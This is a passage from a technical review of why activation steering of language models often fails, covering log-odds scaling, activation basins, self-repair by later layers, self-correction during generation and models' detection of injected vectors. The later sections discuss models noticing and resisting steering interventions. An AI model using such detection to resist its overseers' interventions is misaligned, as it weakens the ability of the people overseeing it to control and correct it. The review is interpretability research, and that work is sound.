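Here α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples that display the behaviour, b is the starting point, and a, γ and β are constants. An S-shaped function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds into a probability. With a = 2, b = −6 and no examples, the result looks like a plateau followed by a jump:

| Steering strength | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
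|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% |

In this example, the first unit of steering raises the log-odds by 2, just as the third does. It only seems to be absorbed because the probability starts so low that the change is hard to see.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes/no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with CAA vectors and up to 128 examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take at a given strength to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B.

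The formula doesn't hold at large strengths, where the probability drifted back to 50% however many examples the prompt contained. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The fit is also weak evidence about single inputs, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts. Each input could stay on a plateau and then switch abruptly from "no" to "yes" at its own threshold. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the average over inputs is still exactly the formula's smooth S-shaped curve.

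### Measurements that separate the two accounts

The simplest test is to plot log-odds instead of probabilities, one input at a time. If steering only adds to the log-odds, the plot is a straight line. If later layers absorb small pushes, the plot is flat at first and then steep. Janiak and colleagues made nearly this measurement for their dissimilar prompts, tracking the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions, which equals the log-odds of one token against the other. The difference stayed flat and then jumped, which the S-shaped conversion to probabilities cannot cause.

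Measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured distances between late activations, before the model computes any probabilities. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the MLP blocks were most sensitive to changes in their input where the output jumped. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated one natural activation into another and measured how fast the activations a few layers later changed. They usually found a barrier between the two, a stretch of fast change with slow change on either side. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally had no barrier between them.

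So plotting probabilities does not fully explain the plateaus. But most of these experiments replaced one natural activation with another or rotated early activations, whereas Bigelow and colleagues added a persona vector at the layer where it worked best. When a vector is added later, fewer layers remain to absorb it. Both accounts could be right if plateaus dominate after early interventions and log-odds add up almost linearly after later ones.

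To test whether log-odds simply add up or later layers correct errors, one could add an ordinary steering vector αv on a single input and record, at each later layer, how much the activation has changed along the directions that carry the behaviour, divided by α. If log-odds simply add up, this ratio stays the same at every strength. If later layers correct errors, it shrinks towards zero from layer to layer for small α and rises sharply once α passes the threshold. Repeating the measurement with the MLP outputs held at their unsteered values could help show whether the MLP blocks absorb the push, but it is not enough on its own, because freezing them removes much of the model's nonlinearity and would make the response to α more linear whatever the MLP blocks were doing. The shrinking change also has to be distinguished from self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of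 an earlier one.

### One strength for inputs with different thresholds

Under either account, different inputs can need different steering strengths. In the log-odds formula with a = 2, an input that starts at b = −2 reaches a probability of 50% at strength 1, while one that starts at b = −6 reaches it at strength 3. At strength 2, the first has a probability of 88% and the second 12%.

The threshold can vary widely between inputs. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed 1,000 natural activations in GPT-2 small towards other natural activations and recorded the push length at which the late layers changed fastest. The average length was 20.6, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If the thresholds are normally distributed, a push of 20.6 is too weak for half the inputs. A push of 25.8 is enough for 84% of them,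 but it is at least about 1.7 times what the most sensitive 16% need. Each input had its own target, so some of the spread comes from the directions, and a single steering vector might produce less spread.

In the log-odds formula, overshooting does no harm because the probability only approaches 100%. If natural activations lie in separate basins, however, too strong a push can carry the activation past the intended one. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16, using the difference between the mean activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia. Along this direction they usually found two basins of slow movement, the first producing English tokens and the second Chinese. Their adaptive method sets the steering strength for each input so that the activation lands where movement is slowest in the second basin. It does not steer if the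 only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese.

The table shows how often the model's top token was clearly not Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from each source.

| Choice of strength | English Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, unscaled | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength for all inputs | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, from the basins | 10.6% | 6.6% |
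| Best strength for each input, chosen after seeing the results | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The last row is evidence that a fixed strength fails on some inputs that another strength would have steered. Some of that row's advantage may be spurious, because a strength that yields a comma also counts as a success. But the share of clearly Chinese tokens on Wikipedia also rose, from 68% with the tuned strength to 79%.

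On Wikipedia, the adaptive method closed 0.6 percentage points of the 6.8-point gap between the tuned strength and the best possible choice. On other web text, it closed 1.6 of 4.3 points. So either overshooting and undershooting the basin are only modest causes of failure in this task, or the slowest point of a basin is a poor guide to the right strength.

Different thresholds can explain why the same vector does nothing on one input and too much on another. They do not readily explain anti-steerable inputs, where the behaviour moves the wrong way, because a push below the threshold leaves the behaviour roughly unchanged. For the behaviour to move the wrong way, the vector would have to carry the activation into some third region or point the wrong way for that input.

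## Self-repair by later layers

When researchers remove part of a language model, later layers often make up for some of the loss within the same forward pass, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair could explain why steering fails, if later layers similarly offset an added vector.

In self-repair, later layers respond to the change, unlike on an activation plateau, and their response cancels part of it. This happens before the model produces the next token, so it is different from a model correcting itself in words.

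### Measuring the compensation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, base their definition on an attention head's direct effect, which is what the head adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. They remove the head by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text, which brings the direct effect close to zero. Then

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

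Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, so removing it would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Backup and erasure

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention and MLP blocks one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. They found two kinds of compensation:

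- Backup: a later attention block adds more to the answer's logit than it did before. When they removed attention block 18, for example, block 20 made up part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.
- Reduced erasure: late MLP blocks normally lower the logit of the most probable token. When an attention block that raised this logit is missing, they lower it less.

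After removals in the middle layers, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP blocks' share grew with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect hardly correlated with the change in the logit after removal.

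They traced part of the compensation to erasure neurons, single MLP neurons whose output opposes that of an earlier component. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and an erasure neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head then lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most offset 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

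### The contribution of normalization

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP block comes after them. Only the final normalization does. Let r be the final activation, S the number by which normalization divides it, and L the direction that gives the token's logit, with the learned weights included. Then

logit = L·r/S.

Removing a head changes r by ΔH and the divisor to S′. The head's direct effect changes by ΔDE = L·ΔH/S, so the new logit is

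L·(r + ΔH)/S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the activation. The normalization scale after removal, S′, is then smaller than the original scale S, and normalization amplifies everything that remains. If the logit was 10, the removed head's direct effect was 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02·10 − 1.02·0.5 = −0.31. It would have fallen by 0.5 if the scale had stayed the same, so normalization alone has repaired 0.19.

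Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. This figure is rough, because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 after a few extreme values dominated the average. In places they also call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example of the head worth 0.5, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the self-repair of 0.3.

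Steering usually lengthens the activation, which reverses the effect. Suppose the final activation has length 100 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 50. The new length is 111.8, so S/S′ = 100/111.8 = 0.894. The logits start at 10 for "No" and 6 for "Yes", and the vector's direct effect is 3 on "Yes" and 0 on "No".

| | Before steering | After steering, without renormalizing | After steering, with normalization |
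|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Yes" | 6 | 9 | 8.05 |
| Logit of "No" | 10 | 10 | 8.94 |
| "Yes" minus "No" | −4 | −1 | −0.89 |

The gap between "Yes" and "No" moves by 3.11, slightly more than it would without normalization. The logit of "Yes" rises by only 2.05 instead of 3, which looks like resistance to steering, but the logit of "No" falls at the same time. If "Yes" had started 4 ahead, the gap would have grown by only 2.26. Final normalization therefore reduces the lead of whichever answer was already ahead. It multiplies all the logits by the same number, so it cannot change which one is largest and is a poor explanation for a steering vector that fails to change the answer.

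### From removing to adding

A backup component that becomes active only when something is missing should not respond to an added vector, but an erasure neuron would. If the neuron subtracts 0.7 for every unit that it reads, 0.3 of every unit that steering adds remains. Steering would then be weak, but raising its strength by a factor of 3.3 would restore the full effect, if the text stayed coherent. The input would become anti-steerable only if the neuron subtracted more than it read. The overcorrections that Rushing and Nanda observed make this conceivable, but they occurred after removals, not additions.

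It therefore matters whether compensation starts only after a loss or is present all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this on true/false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved the signal from these neurons in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, rather than just removing it.

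The responses followed nearly straight lines, and lines fitted to three values predicted the values in between fairly well. A component that switched on only after a loss would instead show no response at first and then a jump. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 52 opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. The ratio may differ elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected units whose outputs correspond to words related to truth. But the result suggests that much apparent backup is erasure already present before any intervention, and this kind of erasure should also oppose an added vector.

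The counterweights responded linearly only up to a full swap from true to false. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed further, as strong steering does, the response levelled off, so a strong vector could overcome the counterweights. Even a full swap was not neutralized, since it cut the model's preference for the right verdict by more than half. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. This may be because swapping a signal doesn't necessarily shorten the activation, as removing a head does.

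Rushing and Nanda also ran a small experiment in which they added a head's output to the same head's input. Some heads then wrote less, and in one GPT-2 Medium head the reduction grew with the amount added. Others wrote more, so heads respond to additions but don't always oppose them.

Directional ablation is closer to the original experiments than ordinary steering is. It removes the part of the activation along a direction v of length 1:

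h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If later layers write a removed direction back, the behaviour can return. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) studied this regrowth in model merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models. When one direction was removed at depth 8, 98.7% to 99.8% of it was back by the end of the network. But patches that pushed the activation the wrong way still damaged the output, apparently because the damage occurred before the direction regrew. A direction can therefore recover without the behaviour recovering. Removing the direction at every layer would prevent regrowth, but an added vector doesn't need this protection because it is already present.

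### Layers that cancel their predecessors

Some opposition between layers occurs even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Random vectors with this many dimensions would almost never have a cosine below −0.1.

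Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. As the output grew, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction. At zero, the next layer often wrote in the missing output's direction instead. Doubling a layer's output adds to the activations, as steering does, so this is better evidence about steering than removal alone. Beyond twice the normal size, the next layer's ability to cancel the output began to weaken, which they suggest may be why steering often needs large strengths. They did not test this with steering vectors.

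They interpret the cancellation as selective: one layer proposes several features, and the next, with more context, rejects those that do not fit. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less purposeful cause. In most current models, each MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the normalized activation z and writes the product along a fixed direction d:

output = φ(g·z)·(u·z)·d.

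The gate g·z controls how much gets through. The gate is closed when g·z is negative, but the usual functions φ still give a small negative output there. For SiLU, for example, φ(−1) = −0.27. If d points roughly along u, a neuron with a closed gate reads some amount along u and writes a fraction of it back with the opposite sign. At any token, 62% to 83% of the gates are closed, so many neurons do this at once.

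In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, the next MLP block removed 15% to 46% of an average direction. It damped the previous layer's output from a different token at least as much as what that layer had just written, so the damping was not specific to the latter. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually removing the negative part of φ, the damping vanished and adjacent layers stopped cancelling. Both the damping and the cancellation remained in an otherwise identical training run with φ unchanged.

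If every layer removed 30% of a steering vector, about 17% (0.7⁵) would be left after five layers. This estimate is rough because attention also writes to the residual stream and individual directions vary a lot. The next MLP block amplified between a fifth and a third of the directions. That variation might help explain why two vectors of equal length can have very different effects, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not steer their models. One test would be to steer both versions of the Qwen model with equivalent vectors. If closed gates weaken steering, the version without the negative part should need less strength.

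### Following an added vector through the layers

A few experiments have tracked steering vectors directly. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector v at one layer and measured how much of the change remained along v in later layers:

(h_steered − h_unsteered)·v/|v|.

This number would stay constant if later blocks did not respond to the vector. It decayed exponentially, so their outputs must have partly cancelled the vector. The steered activation also became more similar in direction to the unsteered one, but that is weaker evidence, because activations grow with depth and the vector's share would shrink anyway. The paper uses the decay to help explain why vectors added in late layers fail. That explanation is hard to follow, because a vector added late passes through fewer layers and should lose less.

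*Stories in Space* (2026) used the weights of linear probes as steering vectors. Steering at one layer did not change the model's behaviour, and probes in later layers showed the effect disappearing within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers preserved the effect up to the output. Self-repair would explain both results, but the effect may also have lasted because steering at several layers adds more in total. And since each layer had its own probe, the vector from single-layer steering might have remained in the activation along a direction that the later probes did not detect.

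*Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of recovery. It studies diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps. Their activations encode an estimate of how far this process has progressed. Rulli and colleagues changed this estimate by adding the difference between the mean activations for two stages. At layer 29 of LLaDA, this raised or lowered the model's confidence, as intended. In early layers, it had little more effect than adding a random vector. After steering at layer 6, probes showed the estimate returning almost to its original value by the final blocks, except when the target was extreme.

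In this case, though, later layers could recompute the correct value because the input still showed which tokens were masked. They may also be able to recompute other facts that the prompt determines, such as the day of the week in a question about Monday. A prompt rarely determines how flattering the reply should be, so later layers may have less to restore.

Other results are evidence against strong self-repair. Sinii and colleagues added vectors they had trained for maths problems and tracked the resulting shifts through the model. The shifts became less aligned with one another, but their cosine similarity stayed above 0.3 and rose again in later layers. They had changed direction but not disappeared. However, the vectors were trained for their effect on the final answer, so their effects may be unusually likely to persist through later layers.

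In freezing experiments by Cheng and colleagues, keeping the MLP blocks from responding to a refusal vector made steering much weaker. It should have made steering stronger if the blocks mainly opposed the vector. On balance, the blocks carried the vector's effect forward, although some of their neurons may have opposed it.

There is direct evidence that later layers can weaken an added vector, but only indirect evidence that this causes steering to fail. The original definition of self-repair, which compares total and direct effects, does not settle the question. A vector added in the middle of the model is meant to act through later components, so its total effect can exceed its direct effect even when some of them strongly oppose it. A better test would take inputs on which steering fails, find the later components whose direct effects moved against the target, and hold only those at their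 unsteered values. If steering then worked, and holding the same number of other components fixed in the same way made no difference, self-repair would be the cause.

### Why models repair themselves

McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so would encourage it to develop backups. Four other explanations remain, and they make different predictions about steering.

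| Explanation | Main idea | Expected response to an added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Natural dropout | Training updates occasionally break components, so backups are useful during training | Little, because nothing is missing |
| Iterative inference | Each layer treats the activation as a draft of the answer and reduces its error | Opposition when the vector conflicts with the context, with more layers to correct an early vector |
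| Propose and reject | Each layer suggests features, and the next removes unsuitable ones | Removal of concepts that do not fit the context, mostly in the next layer |
| By-product | Normalization and closed gates alter activations for unrelated reasons | Weakening of most directions, whether or not they fit |

Natural dropout is a conjecture by McGrath and colleagues, who did not test it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan weakened the case for propose and reject by showing that the supposed signs of selective correction also appear for another token's output. But they tested whole directions, so later layers might still reject particular features.

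One could test whether self-repair is iterative inference or a by-product by adding the same vector to texts that support the concept and texts that contradict it, then measuring how fast the vector fades. It should fade faster in the contradicting texts if self-repair is iterative inference, and at about the same rate in both if it is a by-product.

Rushing and Nanda favour iterative inference as an explanation for part of self-repair. Their best example is a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right name. Certain heads copy the name, and removing them causes heads in later layers to copy it instead. The later heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they are not only backups. They also start copying when they receive the activation that the earlier heads normally read. This suggests that the earlier heads' output normally indicates to later heads that the name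 has already been copied.

But disturbances shrink little with depth in some models, although they should shrink in most if every layer reduced the error in the draft. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) altered the wording of prompts and measured how much of the initial difference in the activations had disappeared by the last layer. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, 21% to 60% of the difference disappeared. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, at most 5% did for every kind of alteration except homophones. Adjacent layers in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families do cancel each other, so cancellation evidently does not guarantee recovery. Altering the wording is a different disturbance from adding a steering vector, but these results make it unlikely that all models correct errors equally well.

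Rushing and Nanda also note that some heads with basic functions, such as looking up the previous token or continuing a repeated pattern, do not seem to have backups. Some computations may be too complex for several layers to repeat. If iterative inference explains the other cases, steering at one layer should suppress a task that needs one dedicated circuit more easily than a task that many layers can perform.

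## Recovery while the model is writing

Self-repair takes place within one forward pass, but steering can also lose its effect over a longer answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so if steering pushes the model off-topic, its input soon includes its own off-topic text. The model can then return to the topic, even though the steering vector is still active at every token.

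The model may recover in this way because it reacts to the text, as it would to a mistake that someone else had written. Or it may react to the unusual activations themselves, and only this would be internal monitoring.

### Explicit restarts in five models

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance. They gave 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet or calculate a probability, to five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. While each model answered, they added the direction of a randomly chosen SAE latent at every token. They excluded latents relevant to the question and abstract latents, whose influence is harder to recognize as off-topic.

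For each latent, they looked for the steering strength at which first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100 for answering the question. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only where the answer explicitly restarted, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right".

In one case, steering with a latent for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which is about optics.

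Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. The last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of these, so 3.8% of all answers were successful recoveries. In the other four models, at most 1.2% of answers contained a restart and fewer than 1% recovered. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart, so steering causes them. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so the effect isn't specific to SAE latents.

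It is unclear whether the 70B model recovers more often because it is larger. McKenzie and colleagues steered it 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% in the other models, and steering earlier leaves more layers that can respond. They also chose that layer partly because recovery was easier to see there, so 3.8% may be higher than the rate at other layers.

Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. In a separate test that used the same strength for every latent, the rate of successful recovery peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the average threshold. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, and stronger steering makes the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

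### A reaction to the text

To test whether the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, McKenzie and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B continue the beginnings of steered answers without steering.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|
| Steered throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |
| Unsteered, after 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
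| Unsteered, after 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, after 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |

(The steered rate is below 7.4% because this test needed questions that had produced long off-topic passages, which excludes those where the model corrected itself early.)

The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. An internal signal may also contribute while the vector is active, but these results can be explained without one.

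Staying on topic after the restart is harder to explain, because the vector is still pushing the other way. The new on-topic text might be enough to keep the answer on track. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes of recovery by scoring steered text in three situations:

- With nothing before it, it scored 8.7.
- After an on-topic passage written without steering, as long as the corrected part of the original answer, it scored 30.4.
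- The model's own text after its restart scored 54.5.

The on-topic passage therefore accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or about half. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or that restarting may activate internal mechanisms that resist the vector.

Selection could also explain part of the remaining half. McKenzie and colleagues define a recovery as a restart after which the score improved. If they chose the 447 episodes by that definition, the model's own continuations were selected for going well, while the continuations in the other two conditions were not. Including the failed restarts would show how much of the difference comes from selection.

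### Latents linked to restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for SAE latents that contribute to restarts. They found 26 whose activity differed between ordinary answers and answers shuffled among the questions. Setting these latents to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as without this change. Setting random latents with similar activity to zero did not reduce restarts.

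This is good evidence that the 26 latents contribute to restarts, at least on the original questions. On 20 new questions, restarts fell from about 23 to 14 in roughly 240 answers per condition. That change is in the same direction, but the sample is too small to be sure.

This result is much weaker evidence of an internal monitor. Three quarters of the restarts remained after the latents were switched off. Some of the latents are more active when the text is off topic and others when it is on topic, and switching off either kind seemed to reduce restarts. Even a latent that reliably detected off-topic content could be responding to the text rather than to the steering vector.

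Prompting had a larger effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded in both cases, so the gain came from more frequent restarts. Prompts that told the model an SAE latent was steering it, and even named the latent, helped less than this instruction.

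Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also increased restarts without raising the success rate. The training did not include steering, so it may have taught the model only to write phrases of self-correction.

A more direct test for internal monitoring would be to keep the vector active, replace the off-topic text with on-topic text, and count restarts. If the model still wrote "wait, that's not right", off-topic text could not be the reason.

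### Gemma 3 and the caracara

A small experiment in the blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that larger models may resist steering in another way. Its author had Claude build a steering vector from two sentences, one calling the caracara (a kind of falcon) an owl and the other calling it a hawk. The vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk". Claude then added it at various strengths while Gemma 3 models of different sizes answered a question about what type of bird a caracara is.

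Smaller models began to answer "owl" at steering strengths that left their scores on five simple coding questions mostly intact. Larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The range of usable strengths also narrowed with model size on two more questions, which were tried only on the three smallest models.

The author suspects that larger models are harder to steer mostly because they recall facts more redundantly, through circuits spread over more layers, so a single vector has difficulty overriding them. This would make steering harder within each forward pass and need not involve any recovery during writing. The experiment did not measure whether the models changed course in the middle of an answer.

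Commenters raised several objections:

- The vector was crude, and steering more layers or using a better method might work.
- Representations may be more complex in larger models, so simple addition may push activations further from natural ones.
- The resistance may come from self-repair.

The first objection is particularly serious because one sentence pair gives a very noisy estimate of a direction, and the noise may differ between models. The author replied that the post was only meant to point out a possible problem, and that false facts may be unusually hard targets. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about steering in general. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* also found that CAA becomes less effective in larger models, but that doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

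### Can models detect an injected vector?

Recovery could begin earlier if models detected the vector itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before the word had appeared in its answer. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one.

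A model may answer "yes" without having detected an injected vector. According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injected vectors made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" even to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey found no such bias in Opus 4.1 at the strength used. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by asking three smaller models which of ten tokens the researchers had altered. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance, but only on concepts chosen because they were easy to locate.

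These reports may require only limited access to the model's internal state. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) posed a similar question about nine sentences and found that a linear probe could locate the altered one in 37% of cases, even in an untrained network. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought too, so they may detect that something is unusual but not that their activations were changed.

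That difference matters less for steering than for introspection. A general signal that something is wrong could be enough to trigger a correction if it influenced what the model wrote next.

Models may also detect more than they report. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

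### Detection without resistance

A model can detect a steering vector and still give the answer the vector pushes towards. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts, then steered five of them towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions. The table shows how often each model detected injected concepts and how often it gave the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce.

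| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Fine-tuning made every model easier to steer, probably because the models stayed fluent at high strengths and not because they could detect the vector. The untrained models often wrote gibberish at those strengths, which did not count as the intended wrong answer, whereas the trained models gave that answer. Fine-tuning also did general damage, reducing Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

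Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal behind the report does not feed back into how the model computes its answer. Their results show that a model can detect steering without resisting it. But the training did not reward correct answers under steering, so the results do not rule out that a model could learn to use the signal.

Some of Lindsey's examples show the same separation without training. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another case, it denied an injection, wrote the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported that something was odd. The second case looks like the restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, where the text was enough to trigger the correction.

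### How much ordinary failure this explains

Recovery during writing probably explains little of the steering failure in the experiments described so far. Many of them, including those by Tan and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, measured a single answer token, so the model had no steered text to read. Steering still failed on many inputs.

In longer answers, 3.8% is a small share, and it was measured with vectors chosen to be irrelevant to the question. A passage about body positions in an answer about probability is an obvious mistake. A reply that is too flattering or too cautious still addresses the question, so the model has less reason to start again. Whether models recover from steering towards such traits is an open question.

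The true rate of recovery could be higher than 3.8%, because an answer can drift back to the topic without any explicit remark about the change. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure this silent recovery with a second scoring prompt, but they dropped it because it gave high scores to many answers in which a human saw little recovery.

Newer models may also recover more often. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and had no special training in self-correction, whereas reasoning models often correct themselves even without steering. In these models, a vector could change the first few sentences of a long answer without changing its conclusion. Scoring the beginning and the end separately would reveal this failure, which a single score for the whole answer can hide.
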